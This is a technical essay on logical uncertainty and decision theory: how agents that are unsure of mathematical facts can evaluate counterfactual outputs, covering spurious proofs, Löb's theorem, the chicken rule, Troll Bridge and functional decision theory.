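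Suppose P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.5, which add up to 1.2, and "A and not A" has probability 0.2. This is a simple case of non-classical probability, in which the weights on worlds still add up to 1 but the worlds follow a different logic. In a world where A is both true and false, "A or Z" and "not A" are both true, but Z can be false. The proof of Z from a contradiction therefore fails at its last step, which infers Z from those two statements.

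This logic also blocks inferences that an agent needs. A world program may run one line if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. To trace the program, the agent has to infer "tails" from "heads or tails" and "not heads", which is the step this logic blocks. The weaker logic has its own theorems and consequences, some of them very hard to find. If every world obeys the logic, the reasoner is certain of all those theorems. Skipper and Bjerring conclude that she is still omniscient, but about a different logic. They add that people fall short of omniscience because their resources are limited, not because they use an unusual logic.

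Skipper and Bjerring show that requiring worlds to respect only obvious inferences fails as a compromise, because a world that respects all obvious inferences must also respect every proof built from them, however long. Suppose A implies B by a proof of a thousand obvious steps, and a world makes A true but not B. At some step in the proof, the world must make the premises true but not the conclusion, so it violates an obvious inference.

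The same argument applies to execution histories. Suppose `slow()` returns 1, but a history of its run ends with 0. If the history records every step, at least one step must differ from what the code requires, perhaps by adding 3 and 4 and getting 8. Anyone who checked that step would see the error. If histories could not contain obvious errors, the only possible complete history would be the actual one, and the programmer would again have to be certain of the digit.

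A contradictory history must therefore contain an obvious error or leave out the steps where the error would appear. The histories in the ticket example leave out those steps. One includes the result that `slow()` returns 0 but omits the week of computation before it. So how easily an agent can refute a history depends partly on how detailed its description is.

Skipper and Bjerring's own solution keeps unrestricted worlds but limits how many inferences a person can make from a world, using a chosen set of rules. Suppose the only rule allows her to infer either part of an "and" statement. She can infer "A and B" from "(A and B) and (A and B)" in one step, and A in two. She can give A the total probability of the worlds from which she can infer it in at most n steps. The limit n can be small for an ordinary person and larger for a logician. Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the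 problem of logical omniscience* uses the same approach for belief without probabilities.

This approach describes someone who can reason a little and may not yet have drawn every easy conclusion. But an agent also needs a rule for what to do when its reasoning exposes a contradiction.

### Deleting the contradictions that an agent finds

The simplest rule is to delete a history once the agent has refuted it, then scale up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. The two small, original cases below show what this rule does.

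In the first case, the predictor in Counterfactual Mugging forecasts the agent's choice by running `copy`, a translation of S into another programming language. The agent knows that S and `copy` return the same output on every input, but it has not yet applied this to the input "heads". It gives equal probability to all four pairs of outputs:

| S("heads") | `copy("heads")` | Before the inference | After the inference |
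|---|---|---|---|
| "pay" | "pay" | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| "pay" | "refuse" | 1/4 | 0 |
| "refuse" | "pay" | 1/4 | 0 |
| "refuse" | "refuse" | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Before the inference, the forecast looks independent of the agent's choice. The probability that `copy` returns "pay" is 1/2 whether the agent pays or refuses, so p − q = 0. Paying has expected utility 2,550 and refusing has 2,600, so the agent refuses. Once the agent applies what it knows to "heads", it deletes the two pairs that do not match, which makes p = 1 and q = 0. Paying now has expected utility 5,050 and refusing has 100, so the agent pays.

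Paying is better if a forecast is right with probability above 0.505. The agent started at 0.5, so it does not need to be certain that the outputs match. Even a slight suspicion that `copy` is equivalent to S would be enough.

The result is different if the agent adds inferences without deleting anything. In Skipper and Bjerring's definition, each world keeps its probability when the agent adds an inference to it. If the agent adds the missing inferences about `copy` to all four worlds, each mismatched world contains both "`copy` returns 'pay'" and "`copy` returns 'refuse'". Each claim is then true in three of the four worlds and has probability 3/4. To get usable values of p and q, the agent has to discard the worlds in which it has exposed a contradiction.

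The second case has two sentences, a and b, that are in fact equivalent. The agent has noticed no relation between them and gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4. It then proves that a implies b, which rules out "a and not b". Later it proves that b implies a, which rules out "b and not a":

| Combination | At the start | After "a implies b" | After both proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
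| a and not b | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| b and not a | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| neither | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The probability of a falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then returns to 1/2. If the agent finds the proofs in the other order, the probability of a rises to 2/3 before returning to 1/2. Both orders lead to the same final probabilities, but the agent may have to act after finding only one proof. If it is then offered a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if a is true, it refuses when the probability is 1/3 and buys when it is 2/3.

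The change also depends on probabilities that the agent may never have considered. Suppose it has settled only that a and b each have probability 1/2. The combination "a and not b" could then have any probability t from 0 to 1/2. Deleting it changes the probability of a to

(1/2 − t) / (1 − t)

This equals 1/2 if t is 0, 1/3 if t is 1/4, and 0 if t is 1/2. Pettigrew makes a related point about updating. A person with probabilities for A, B and C may have none for the eight separate worlds, so she can't use her old probabilities to calculate which way of updating has the best expected result.

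### Learning that one claim implies another

Deleting combinations of truth values can also fail to reflect what a reasoner has learned. Daniel Garber examined this problem in 1983 using the example of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in the orbit (E) long before Einstein's field equations (H), and the discovery that H implied E counted in favour of H. But if a physicist is already certain of E, "H and not E" already has probability 0, so deleting it does not raise the probability of H.

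Garber's solution was to treat "H implies E" as a separate sentence with its own probability. With E certain, four worlds remain. The following weights are an original illustration:

| H | "H implies E" | Before | After learning the implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| true | false | 0.1 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| false | false | 0.5 | 0 |

The new sentence raises the probability of H from 0.3 to 0.5 because it means that logic connects H with E, not merely that H and "not E" are not both true.

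Pettigrew points out that the physicist must also learn what "H implies E" means. Until she does, she may allow a world in which "H implies E" and H are both true but E is false. She can delete this world directly once she understands the sentence, without learning that any sentence already on her list is true. He concludes that an account of logical learning needs both conditioning on sentences and deleting worlds directly.

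Garber's method still requires too much logical ability. It applies the probability rules to every sentence built from the chosen ones with "and", "or" and "not", so the reasoner must be certain of every logical truth among them. A truth table for 300 basic sentences has 2^300 rows, a number with 91 digits.

### Theorems in a misleading order

A reasoner who deletes contradictions can end up with extreme probabilities even if every theorem she learns is true. Suppose she assigns probability 1/2 to a sentence *a*, and a teacher has a supply of theorems that she does not yet recognise as theorems. She assigns each of these probability 1/2, independently of *a* and of the others. If *b* is one of them, then "*a* implies *b*" is also a theorem, whether or not *a* is true. When the teacher proves "*a* implies *b*", the reasoner deletes "*a* and not *b*", which halves the odds of *a*. After ten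 such proofs, each using a different *b*, the probability of *a* has fallen from 1/2 to 1/1,025. If the teacher instead proves "not *a* implies *b*" for ten different theorems, the odds double each time and the probability of *a* rises to 1,024/1,025.

None of this is evidence about a. If the teacher proves b after "a implies b", the reasoner also deletes "neither a nor b", and a's odds return to their earlier value. The probability moved only because she had learned part of what the teacher knew. This calculation is original, but *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves a much more general result. For any computable probability distribution that is updated on theorems by a certain natural form of conditioning, some order of proofs keeps the probabilities from ever converging. For a wide variety of sentences, someone who chooses the proofs can also push the probability as far up or down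 as they like at any time. Even without a hostile teacher, a reasoner who searches for her own proofs could find them in a misleading order.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that resists this. It treats each theorem the reasoner sees as a random draw from a fixed distribution over sentences, subject to consistency with the earlier draws. The prior has to respect only "and", "or" and "not" at the start, but its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit if the reasoner eventually sees every logical truth. According to a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, the protection is uneven because the fixed distribution adds up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above, say, 0.01. The proof that probabilities can't swing widely therefore covers only finitely many sentences for any given threshold, and the probabilities of all the others can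 still swing between 0.01 and 0.99.

### When only the actual history is left

In the case with `copy`, one of the two pairs that remain after the inference still contradicts the code of S. If the agent will pay, the pair "refuse" and "refuse" is as impossible as the mismatched pairs. The agent can compare paying with refusing only because it has not yet refuted the impossible pair. If it deleted every contradictory history, it would have a single history left, with probability 1. It would then know its output but have no alternative whose expected utility it could calculate.

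*Contaminated Worlds Theory* treats this as a possible way to choose. It discusses functional decision theory, a relative of Dai's theory that asks which output of one's decision procedure would be best. If one supposes that the theory recommends an act it does not recommend, everything becomes provable, whereas supposing that it recommends the right act leads to no contradiction. The essay suggests that someone who could identify and rule out all the "contaminated" worlds would be left only with acts the theory recommends.

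The test for contradiction finds a decision procedure's output whether the procedure is good or bad. If a program always returns "refuse", whatever the payoffs, the test finds "refuse". If a program decides by comparing outputs, the test requires the result of that comparison, because the result determines which world is free of contradiction. An agent that used the test instead of the comparison would have no reason to return one output rather than another.

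### How far a false supposition spreads

An agent that compares outputs therefore has to keep some contradictory histories and specify what happens in each. This is difficult because a false supposition about one computation affects others. If 7 × 8 were 57, a program that looks up the product in a table would return 57, but one that adds seven eight times would still get 56 unless addition changed too. Changing addition would affect every other program that adds. If only the product changed, 56 would equal 57, and subtracting 56 from both sides would give 0 = 1.

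An agent's output is also connected to other computations. Suppose S calculates an expected utility of 10 for buying the programmer's ticket and 0 for refusing, then returns the option with the higher number. For S to refuse, it might have to treat 0 as larger than 10 or get a multiplication wrong. If the world program uses the same comparison or multiplication elsewhere, supposing that S refuses could change those results too. The statement "S returns 'refuse'" does not specify which step of the computation would differ.

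Some researchers on updateless agents argue that the effects of a false mathematical supposition cannot be confined. An agent might estimate a distant digit of pi by many methods at once, including standard formulas, random sampling, encrypted calculations and calculations that check themselves for errors. Supposing consistently that the digit is different would require changing the results of all these methods, then everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics. Some suppositions make no sense even as a starting point. For example, an agent might choose its policy using the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, and nobody can say what it would choose if matrices had no such decomposition.

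A predictor could instead change only the calculations that it recognises as computing the digit. Its forecast would then depend on how the agent does its calculations. Suppose the digit is odd, and the predictor rewards an agent if it judges that the agent would have paid a small sum had the digit been even. Two agents know how to compute the digit, and each does its own calculation when told that the digit is even. If the result is odd, the agent concludes that the predictor is only supposing the situation, so it pays. If the result is even, the agent takes the situation to be real and refuses.

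One agent uses a standard formula, so the predictor changes the result to "even" and forecasts that the agent will refuse. The other uses an encrypted calculation that the predictor does not recognise, so its result remains "odd", and the predictor forecasts that it will pay and gives it the reward. The two agents compute the same digit and follow the same rule, so their rewards differ only because of what the predictor chose to alter. On this view, no fact about mathematics determines what either agent would have done if the digit had been even.

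The argument is weaker if the predictor makes its forecast before anyone can compute the digit. The predictor can use its own conditional probability that the agent will pay if the digit is even, without altering any calculation, because no one involved can yet rule out an even digit. An agent can treat its own output in the same way while it is still deliberating. Once S has finished, however, the record of its run contains the steps that led to its output, and any history with a different output must differ from that record at some step.

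## What "if the algorithm returned this output" means

McAllister's definition of M leaves open what "if" means in "if the algorithm returned this output". It could mean an implication, a conditional probability, or a supposition that a mathematical fact is different. These readings give different numbers and sometimes different decisions.

### An implication between programs

Nesov read it as an implication. He took M to be the probability that the statement "if the agent's program behaves like B, then the world program runs like Y" is true, where B is a possible strategy and Y is a possible history.

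Let p be the probability that the agent behaves like B, and let r be the probability that the agent behaves like B and the world runs like Y. The implication is false only when the agent behaves like B but the world does not run like Y. This has probability p − r, so the implication is true with probability 1 − p + r. Now take n histories that exclude each other and cover every case. Their values of r add up to p, so the probabilities of the n implications add up to

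p + n(1 − p)

With four histories and p = 1/2, the sum is 2.5, but McAllister required it to be 1. If there is more than one history, the sum is 1 only when p = 1, which means the agent is already certain what it will do.

The excess can change a decision. Suppose an agent considering the 40-cent ticket is 90% sure that it will buy, and thinks the slow program equally likely to print 1 or 0. If it uses the probabilities of the implications as weights, it gets these results:

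| Supposed output | Buys, gains 60 | Buys, loses 40 | Refuses, gains 0 | Sum of weights | Weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buy" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 11 |
| "refuse" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 18 |

The agent refuses, although buying has expected utility 10 and refusing has 0. Refusing scores well because the agent is almost sure it will not refuse, which makes nearly every implication that starts with "if the agent refuses" probably true. Dividing each row by its sum would make it total 1, but almost a third of the probability in the "refuse" row would still be assigned to gaining 60 cents from a ticket the agent did not buy.

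An agent can also be right about every implication and still choose badly. A commenter gave an example in the discussion of Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010):

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose M assigns 99% probability to "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 1" and to "if the agent returns 2, the world returns 5". The agent returns 2 and the world returns 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent does not return 1. A test that penalised M only for assigning high probability to false implications would therefore not penalise M here.

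Nesov suggested that the probabilities might come from trying to prove each implication with a few extra assumptions. The more assumptions an implication needed, the less probable it would be. M would then depend on what the agent can derive, not only on what is true. He did not say how to turn these attempts into numbers that add up to 1.

### A conditional probability

With the same p and r, the conditional probability of a history is r/p. These probabilities add up to 1, and a history that contradicts the supposed output has probability 0. In the ticket example, each of the two histories in which the agent buys has probability 0.45/0.9 = 1/2.

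The formula fails when p is 0, as it is under a coherent measure for every output except the real one. Even a small positive p causes trouble, because a slight error in r can then change r/p a great deal. Suppose an agent in Counterfactual Mugging is almost sure that it will pay:

| | Forecast "pay" | Forecast "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.8991 | 0.0999 |
| Agent refuses | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

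The probability of a favourable forecast is 0.9 if the agent pays and 0.1 if it refuses. Paying is better when the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.01, so the agent should pay. But if it makes a small error and moves 0.0081 of probability from "pays, unfavourable forecast" to "refuses, favourable forecast", the two probabilities become about 0.907 and 0.901, and it refuses. The agent therefore has to estimate the probabilities of outputs it hardly ever returns, such as refusing here, much more precisely than the others.

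*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a problem that more precise probabilities would not solve. In its example, an agent will almost certainly take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays damaged its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent is probably damaged, so it would pay a lot to have itself reset. The conditional probability depends on what would cause the agent to take that action, which is irrelevant to how good the action is.

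Their other example is an agent that invests in shares and gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She demands $100 million in two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the agent has received the demand, paying implies there is no scandal and refusing implies there is one. It therefore compares a loss of $100 million with one of $150 million and pays, although paying cannot prevent a scandal.

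This mistake depends on updating. If the agent instead conditions its original probabilities on each policy, refusing costs 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million on average. Paying costs 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, because the researcher then sends the demand whenever there is no scandal. An updateless agent that reads M as a conditional probability therefore refuses. It still has trouble with the cosmic ray example, because the misleading evidence there comes from the supposition itself.

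### A supposition that mathematics is different

Functional decision theory uses a counterlogical, the supposition that something mathematically false is true. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" and imagines that everything computing the same function produces that different conclusion too.

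Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even though neither affects the other. Someone who imagines one correctly giving a different sum has to imagine the other giving that sum too. They call this connection subjunctive dependence.

In Newcomb's Problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take it alone. Her model of the agent computes roughly the same function as the agent, so supposing a different decision means supposing a different forecast too. Taking only the opaque box is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000.

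Functional decision theory and conditional probability can recommend different actions in the Smoking Lesion problem. A lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer, but smoking is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so an agent that compares conditional probabilities may abstain. The lesion does not compute the agent's decision function, so an agent that follows functional decision theory assigns cancer the same probability whether it supposes that it smokes or that it abstains, and it smokes if it enjoys smoking.

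In both problems, it is obvious which things compute the agent's function. The theory has no general method for working out the rest of a world in which the function has a different output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares flag this as their main open question. Schwarz, who had reviewed the paper for a journal, made several objections to their supposition:

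- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept everything that follows from the false assumption. If counterlogicals work in the same way, then a box would be both full and empty if the function had a different output.
- An agent that supposes a different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's probabilities no longer obey the ordinary rules.
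- The supposition concerns one decision problem, but it may affect others. If the function's output on another problem changes too, the theory may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

Requiring ordinary probabilities matters to Yudkowsky and Soares because they claim they can adapt a theorem about causal decision theory, which judges acts only by their effects. According to Schwarz, that theorem assumes that the probabilities stay coherent when one supposes an act.

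Schwarz also gives a case in which the supposition seems to cover too much. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he might never have been born. The theory therefore tells him to have children, although nothing he does now can affect his birth. Dai's revised algorithm can avoid this result if father and son run the same program on different inputs, because a policy may give them different outputs.

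Schwarz asks why the agent does not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" instead. This could be true, since some possible agents choose A. Supposing it avoids the contradiction only if the agent does not also hold its source code fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed that the agent follows their theory, and Schwarz says they do not explain why.

### Replacing M with a search for proofs

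Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways to make counterlogicals precise, one using graphs and the other using proof search. Slepnev's post had earlier used proof search in place of M. Slepnev's agent has its own source code and the source code of the world. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". When the search ends, the agent returns the a from the statement with the highest u.

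Slepnev applied this to a version of Newcomb's Problem with a perfect predictor:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Returning 1 means taking only the opaque box, and returning 2 means taking both. Without examining its own code, the agent can easily prove that returning 1 leads to 1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to 1,000. It therefore returns 1.

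One of the two statements has a false premise, because the agent never returns 2. This isn't a problem as long as the agent's axioms are consistent. Suppose the agent could derive a contradiction from "the agent returns 2" within its length limit. It could then also prove that returning 2 yields an enormous utility, so it would return 2, which would make the axioms inconsistent. The statement about the output the agent does return is true because the agent makes its premise true. Slepnev saw this as progress in explaining how a deterministic program can consider what it "could" do.

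Nesov developed the approach as ambient decision theory, a variant of updateless decision theory that replaces M with first-order logic. The agent treats the world as a fixed definition and infers how the world it defines depends on the agent's own output. Suppose the world program contains two programs, `agent1` and `agent2`, and the agent knows itself as `agent3`. If it can prove that all three return the same output, it can work out what its decision implies, even though `agent3` appears nowhere in the world program. This is how an agent can influence what Nesov called a constant program.

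Nesov also thought that such an agent could decide one output at a time, since it could infer its other outputs as facts about the world. Dai answered that UDT1 already worked that way and had failed in the game with two copies.

Proof search applies more narrowly than M because it requires proofs where M would use probabilities. An agent that strongly suspects but cannot prove that `agent2` is its copy has no way to use that suspicion. Slepnev added that the method explains only an agent's suppositions about itself, and that it will "fail miserably" if one agent uses it to reason about another.

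### Five dollars or ten

An agent that searches for proofs can fail even when its choice is easy. Suppose it may take either $5 or $10:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == "ten" else 5
```

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that can check whether Peano arithmetic proves any given sentence. For each action, the agent tests possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first utility u for which Peano arithmetic proves "if A takes this action, U returns u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. If it tests 5 first for taking the $5 and 0 first for taking the $10, it will take the $5.

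The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let φ be any sentence of arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it proves φ. So Peano arithmetic can prove that a proof of φ would be correct only when it proves φ. This is surprising because people tend to trust proofs in general, whether or not they have one for the sentence in question.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then φ". It runs as follows:

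1. Suppose L is provable. Peano arithmetic can check the proof, so it also proves that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof of φ.
2. Peano arithmetic can carry out step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
3. By assumption, it proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Combining this with step 2 gives "if L is provable, then φ", which is L.
4. L is therefore provable, and Peano arithmetic can check this too. By L, it follows that φ.

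For the choice between $5 and $10, let φ be "A takes five". Suppose that φ is provable:

1. Peano arithmetic then proves that A does not take ten.
2. It therefore proves "if A takes ten, U returns 0", because an implication with a false premise is true.
3. A tests 0 first for taking ten, so it records 0.
4. A tests 5 first for taking five. The code of U makes "if A takes five, U returns 5" easy to prove, so A records 5.
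5. Since 5 is more than 0, A takes five.

Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A takes five' is provable, then A takes five". By Löb's theorem, it proves "A takes five". Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent takes the $5.

The proof that taking the $10 leads to a payoff of 0 is spurious. It is valid, but only because the agent never takes the $10. U does not assign a payoff of 0 to any action.

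The order of the search matters. An agent that first tested a utility of 10 for taking the $10 would record 10 and take the $10. Slepnev's original agent keeps the highest utility it can prove for each action, so a proof of 0 would not stop it from using the easy proof of 10.

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten updateless agents. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) constructs an agent that accepts proofs from outside. If it receives a valid proof that some action is best, it takes that action. A malicious program can keep searching until it finds a spurious proof. If the proof exists, the program finds it, the agent follows it, and the agent's choice makes the spurious statement true. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists, so the agent chooses wrongly even though it checks every step it receives.

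### Making the agent unsure of its own choice

Nesov proposed a repair called playing chicken with the universe. Before its usual search, the agent checks whether it can prove in Peano arithmetic that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once. The proved statement would then be false, so if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent can therefore never reject an action merely because it has proved that it will not take it.

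Testing the highest possible utility first has the same effect. Suppose the agent starts by testing 1,000,000 for both actions. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent does not take ten, it would also prove that taking ten leads to 1,000,000. The agent would then take an action with that recorded value, but it can record that value only for an action it provably does not take. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for these agents, no other way of ordering the tests guarantees the best action in every such world.

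Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that can rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The obvious probabilistic version of the rule is to take any action that has probability 0, but in a framework by Christiano and others, this may only give the action an infinitesimal probability.

Another repair is to have the agent flip a coin between the two actions some small fraction of the time, say 1%. Both actions then always have positive probability, so the conditional expected utilities exist. If the agent otherwise takes the $10, it averages $9.975, so the randomness costs little in this case.

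In Counterfactual Mugging, random choice can change the answer. Suppose the agent normally pays and refuses only when a random device selects refusal, and the predictor forecasts its normal behaviour. The probability of a "pay" forecast is then 1 conditional on either action, so refusing looks better by 50. The agent can learn from random refusals what happens when it departs from its policy, but not what would happen if the policy itself were to refuse.

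Vanessa Kosoy suggested a smoother version of the chicken rule. The agent takes the action a that maximises

E[U | A() = a] − T log Pr[A() = a]

Here T is a small positive number. The first term is the expected utility conditional on the action. The second term grows without limit as the probability of the action approaches 0, so the agent will try an action it has almost ruled out.

A larger T corrects more bad choices but also causes more of them. Suppose the agent has wrongly estimated that taking ten is worth 0 and taking five is worth 5. With T = 1 and natural logarithms, the added term makes it take the $10 if it gives that action a probability below about 0.7%. If the agent has correctly estimated 10 and 5, the same term makes it take the $5 whenever it is more than about 99.3% sure of taking the $10. With T = 0.1, the term changes the agent's choice only if the agent gives the action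 it estimates to be worse a probability below about 2 × 10⁻²², so the term hardly ever causes a bad choice but also hardly ever corrects one. Kosoy thought T should probably shrink towards 0 as the agent gets more computing power.

Kosoy had at first expected the idea to fail for realistic models of logical uncertainty. It seemed to work for one kind of deterministic agent that can reason about itself, but Kosoy found no way to make it stable for agents whose estimates use random numbers.

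### The troll under the bridge

These repairs can be tested on a problem that Demski (2019) describes in *Troll Bridge*, using results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this exactly when the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

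The example began as a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about using proof lengths to judge what would follow from a false statement. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents it as a choice between two actions, without a troll. One action is worth 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the other is worth 5.

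Demski's agent looks for the highest utility that it can prove for each action, so it handles the choice between $5 and $10 correctly. At the bridge, it can reason in Peano arithmetic as follows:

1. Suppose that "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, and that I cross.
2. My code makes me cross only if I have proved some better result for crossing, such as 0 or 10.
3. Peano arithmetic therefore proves two different results for an action that I take, so it is inconsistent.
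4. The troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.

This shows that the statement "if I cross, I get −10" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is provable. The agent can also prove that not crossing is worth 0, so it doesn't cross.

An agent that acts only on proofs understandably doesn't cross, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so the agent cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Demski is troubled instead by the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

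The same problem can arise for an agent that uses probabilities, even though such an agent should be able to weigh the risk. Suppose the agent crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, stays if it gives staying probability 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, only that rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent again proves that crossing leads to −10.

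The argument still works if the explosion is worth only −0.000001. An agent that weighed the risk would then cross unless its probability of an explosion was above 99.99999%. Demski's agent doesn't cross because it has a proof that crossing leads to the explosion, so it assigns probability 1 to an explosion if it crosses.

Random choice does not help if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. The agent can then prove, in the same way, that crossing is bad whenever it happens. Demski sees random choice as related to the chicken rule, with a version between the two in which the agent takes any action whose probability falls below a small threshold. Kosoy's term works much like this intermediate version, so it seems vulnerable to a troll that punishes crossings caused by the term.

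One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that has proved its own consistency really is inconsistent. Demski replied with the example of a chess player, who cannot judge a move insane before working out what it leads to. Otherwise she might avoid a good move because making it would show that she had gone insane, even though the move seems insane only because she avoids it.

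The chicken rule therefore protects against one kind of misleading proof but allows another. Demski did not recommend dropping it, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argued that bets can exploit an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Demski still regarded Troll Bridge as a real problem for agents that use conditional expectations.

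Demski also suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them as r/p. An agent could then evaluate an action of probability 0 and, Demski claims, avoid both spurious proofs and the argument at the bridge. McAllister's M already has this form. The agent at the bridge could reject the inference from "crossing provably leads to −10" to "M gives −10 probability 1 if I cross". But someone would have to specify which proofs M may ignore, because if M ignored all of them, the agent could not use the easy proof that taking ten leads to 10.

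### No fact of the matter, or different source code

Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) starts with a robot that learns its source code is A. It takes action X, although it felt it could have taken Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A always returns X. To keep believing it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A returns Y, and that world is contradictory.

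One of Taylor's alternatives is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before the robot acts, it does not know what it will do, so it can use what each action implies to guide its choice. After it has simulated A, every implication that starts with "if I take Y" is true because its premise is false, so these implications are no longer useful.

On this view, whether an action was good depends on who is judging and how much they have computed. Taylor sees this as a disadvantage because agents with different amounts of computing power cannot easily evaluate each other's choices. The view also allows spurious proofs, so it probably needs the chicken rule, which makes it vulnerable to the Troll Bridge problem.

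Taylor came to prefer the other option, in which the source code depends on the policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, say B, and would have seen B when it looked. On this view, the premise that any history with a different output contradicts the source code is false, because the code in that history would be different too. This also fits Schwarz's suggestion that the agent should suppose it is another kind of agent.

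Spurious proofs are less of a problem here. A proof that the robot takes X relies on the robot having code A, but when the robot supposes that it takes Y, it also supposes that it has different code. It therefore can't use the proof to infer anything about Y. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary.

The drawback is that what the robot sees now depends on what it does later. If it had code B, its programmers must have written B, so something earlier must also have been different. Taylor accepts that supposing different code means supposing a different past, and thinks the difference could ultimately lie in the initial conditions, random events or even the laws of physics.

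Demski doubts that such distant worlds are a good guide to action. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which always yields 10 utility, and right, which yields 5. It has learned this and will go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world that produced an agent that goes right despite the same experience, and that world may be very different from its own. As an original illustration, suppose right yields 5 in 90% of these worlds and 100 in the rest. Going right then has an expected utility of 14.5, so the agent goes right and gets 5 instead of 10.

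Taylor agreed that this was a problem, but did not think counterlogicals avoided it. If the agent's code is built to choose the best option, it is also strange to suppose that the code returns "right" when left is obviously better. Taylor found it easier to suppose that the agent is not a perfect optimiser.

A commenter suggested changing as little of the code as possible, so that the alternative program is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but Taylor noted that it still doesn't fully determine which alternative program to use. A special case added to the code may also be the kind of reason for crossing a bridge that a troll would punish.

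### The policy as a free variable

The supposition is much easier to make if the world program takes the policy as an argument. An account from 2026 presents functional decision theory this way, as a search over programs. The agent runs the world program with each possible policy and chooses the policy that gives the highest result. No run contains a contradiction, because each policy returns the outputs that the agent supposes.

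In that account, two identical players in a Prisoner's Dilemma both call the same argument, `policy`. The search gives 10 for a policy of cooperating and −5 for a policy of defecting, so it chooses cooperation. A perfect predictor in Newcomb's Problem also calls `policy`. Under this method, functional and causal decision theory differ in how they describe the world, with causal decision theory in effect adding a line that lets the agent override its policy after the predictor has run it.

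A free variable captures every dependence that the world program expresses as a call to `policy`. It misses those that somebody would first have to discover. One example is the predictor in Counterfactual Mugging that runs `copy`, the translated version of the agent:

```
def P(policy):
    heads = 0 if policy("heads") == "pay" else 100
    tails = 10100 if copy("heads") == "pay" else 100
    return (heads + tails) / 2
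```

The search changes `policy` but leaves `copy` alone. Whatever `copy` returns, refusing gives 50 more than paying, so the search chooses to refuse. If a programmer notices that `copy` is equivalent to the agent and replaces it with `policy`, the search chooses to pay.

The method also doesn't account for a predictor that reads the search's code instead of running the policy the search returns. Benson-Tilsen notes that substituting policies into the world program would evaluate them correctly in the paper's simple worlds, but uses proofs about the agent's actual output because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning.

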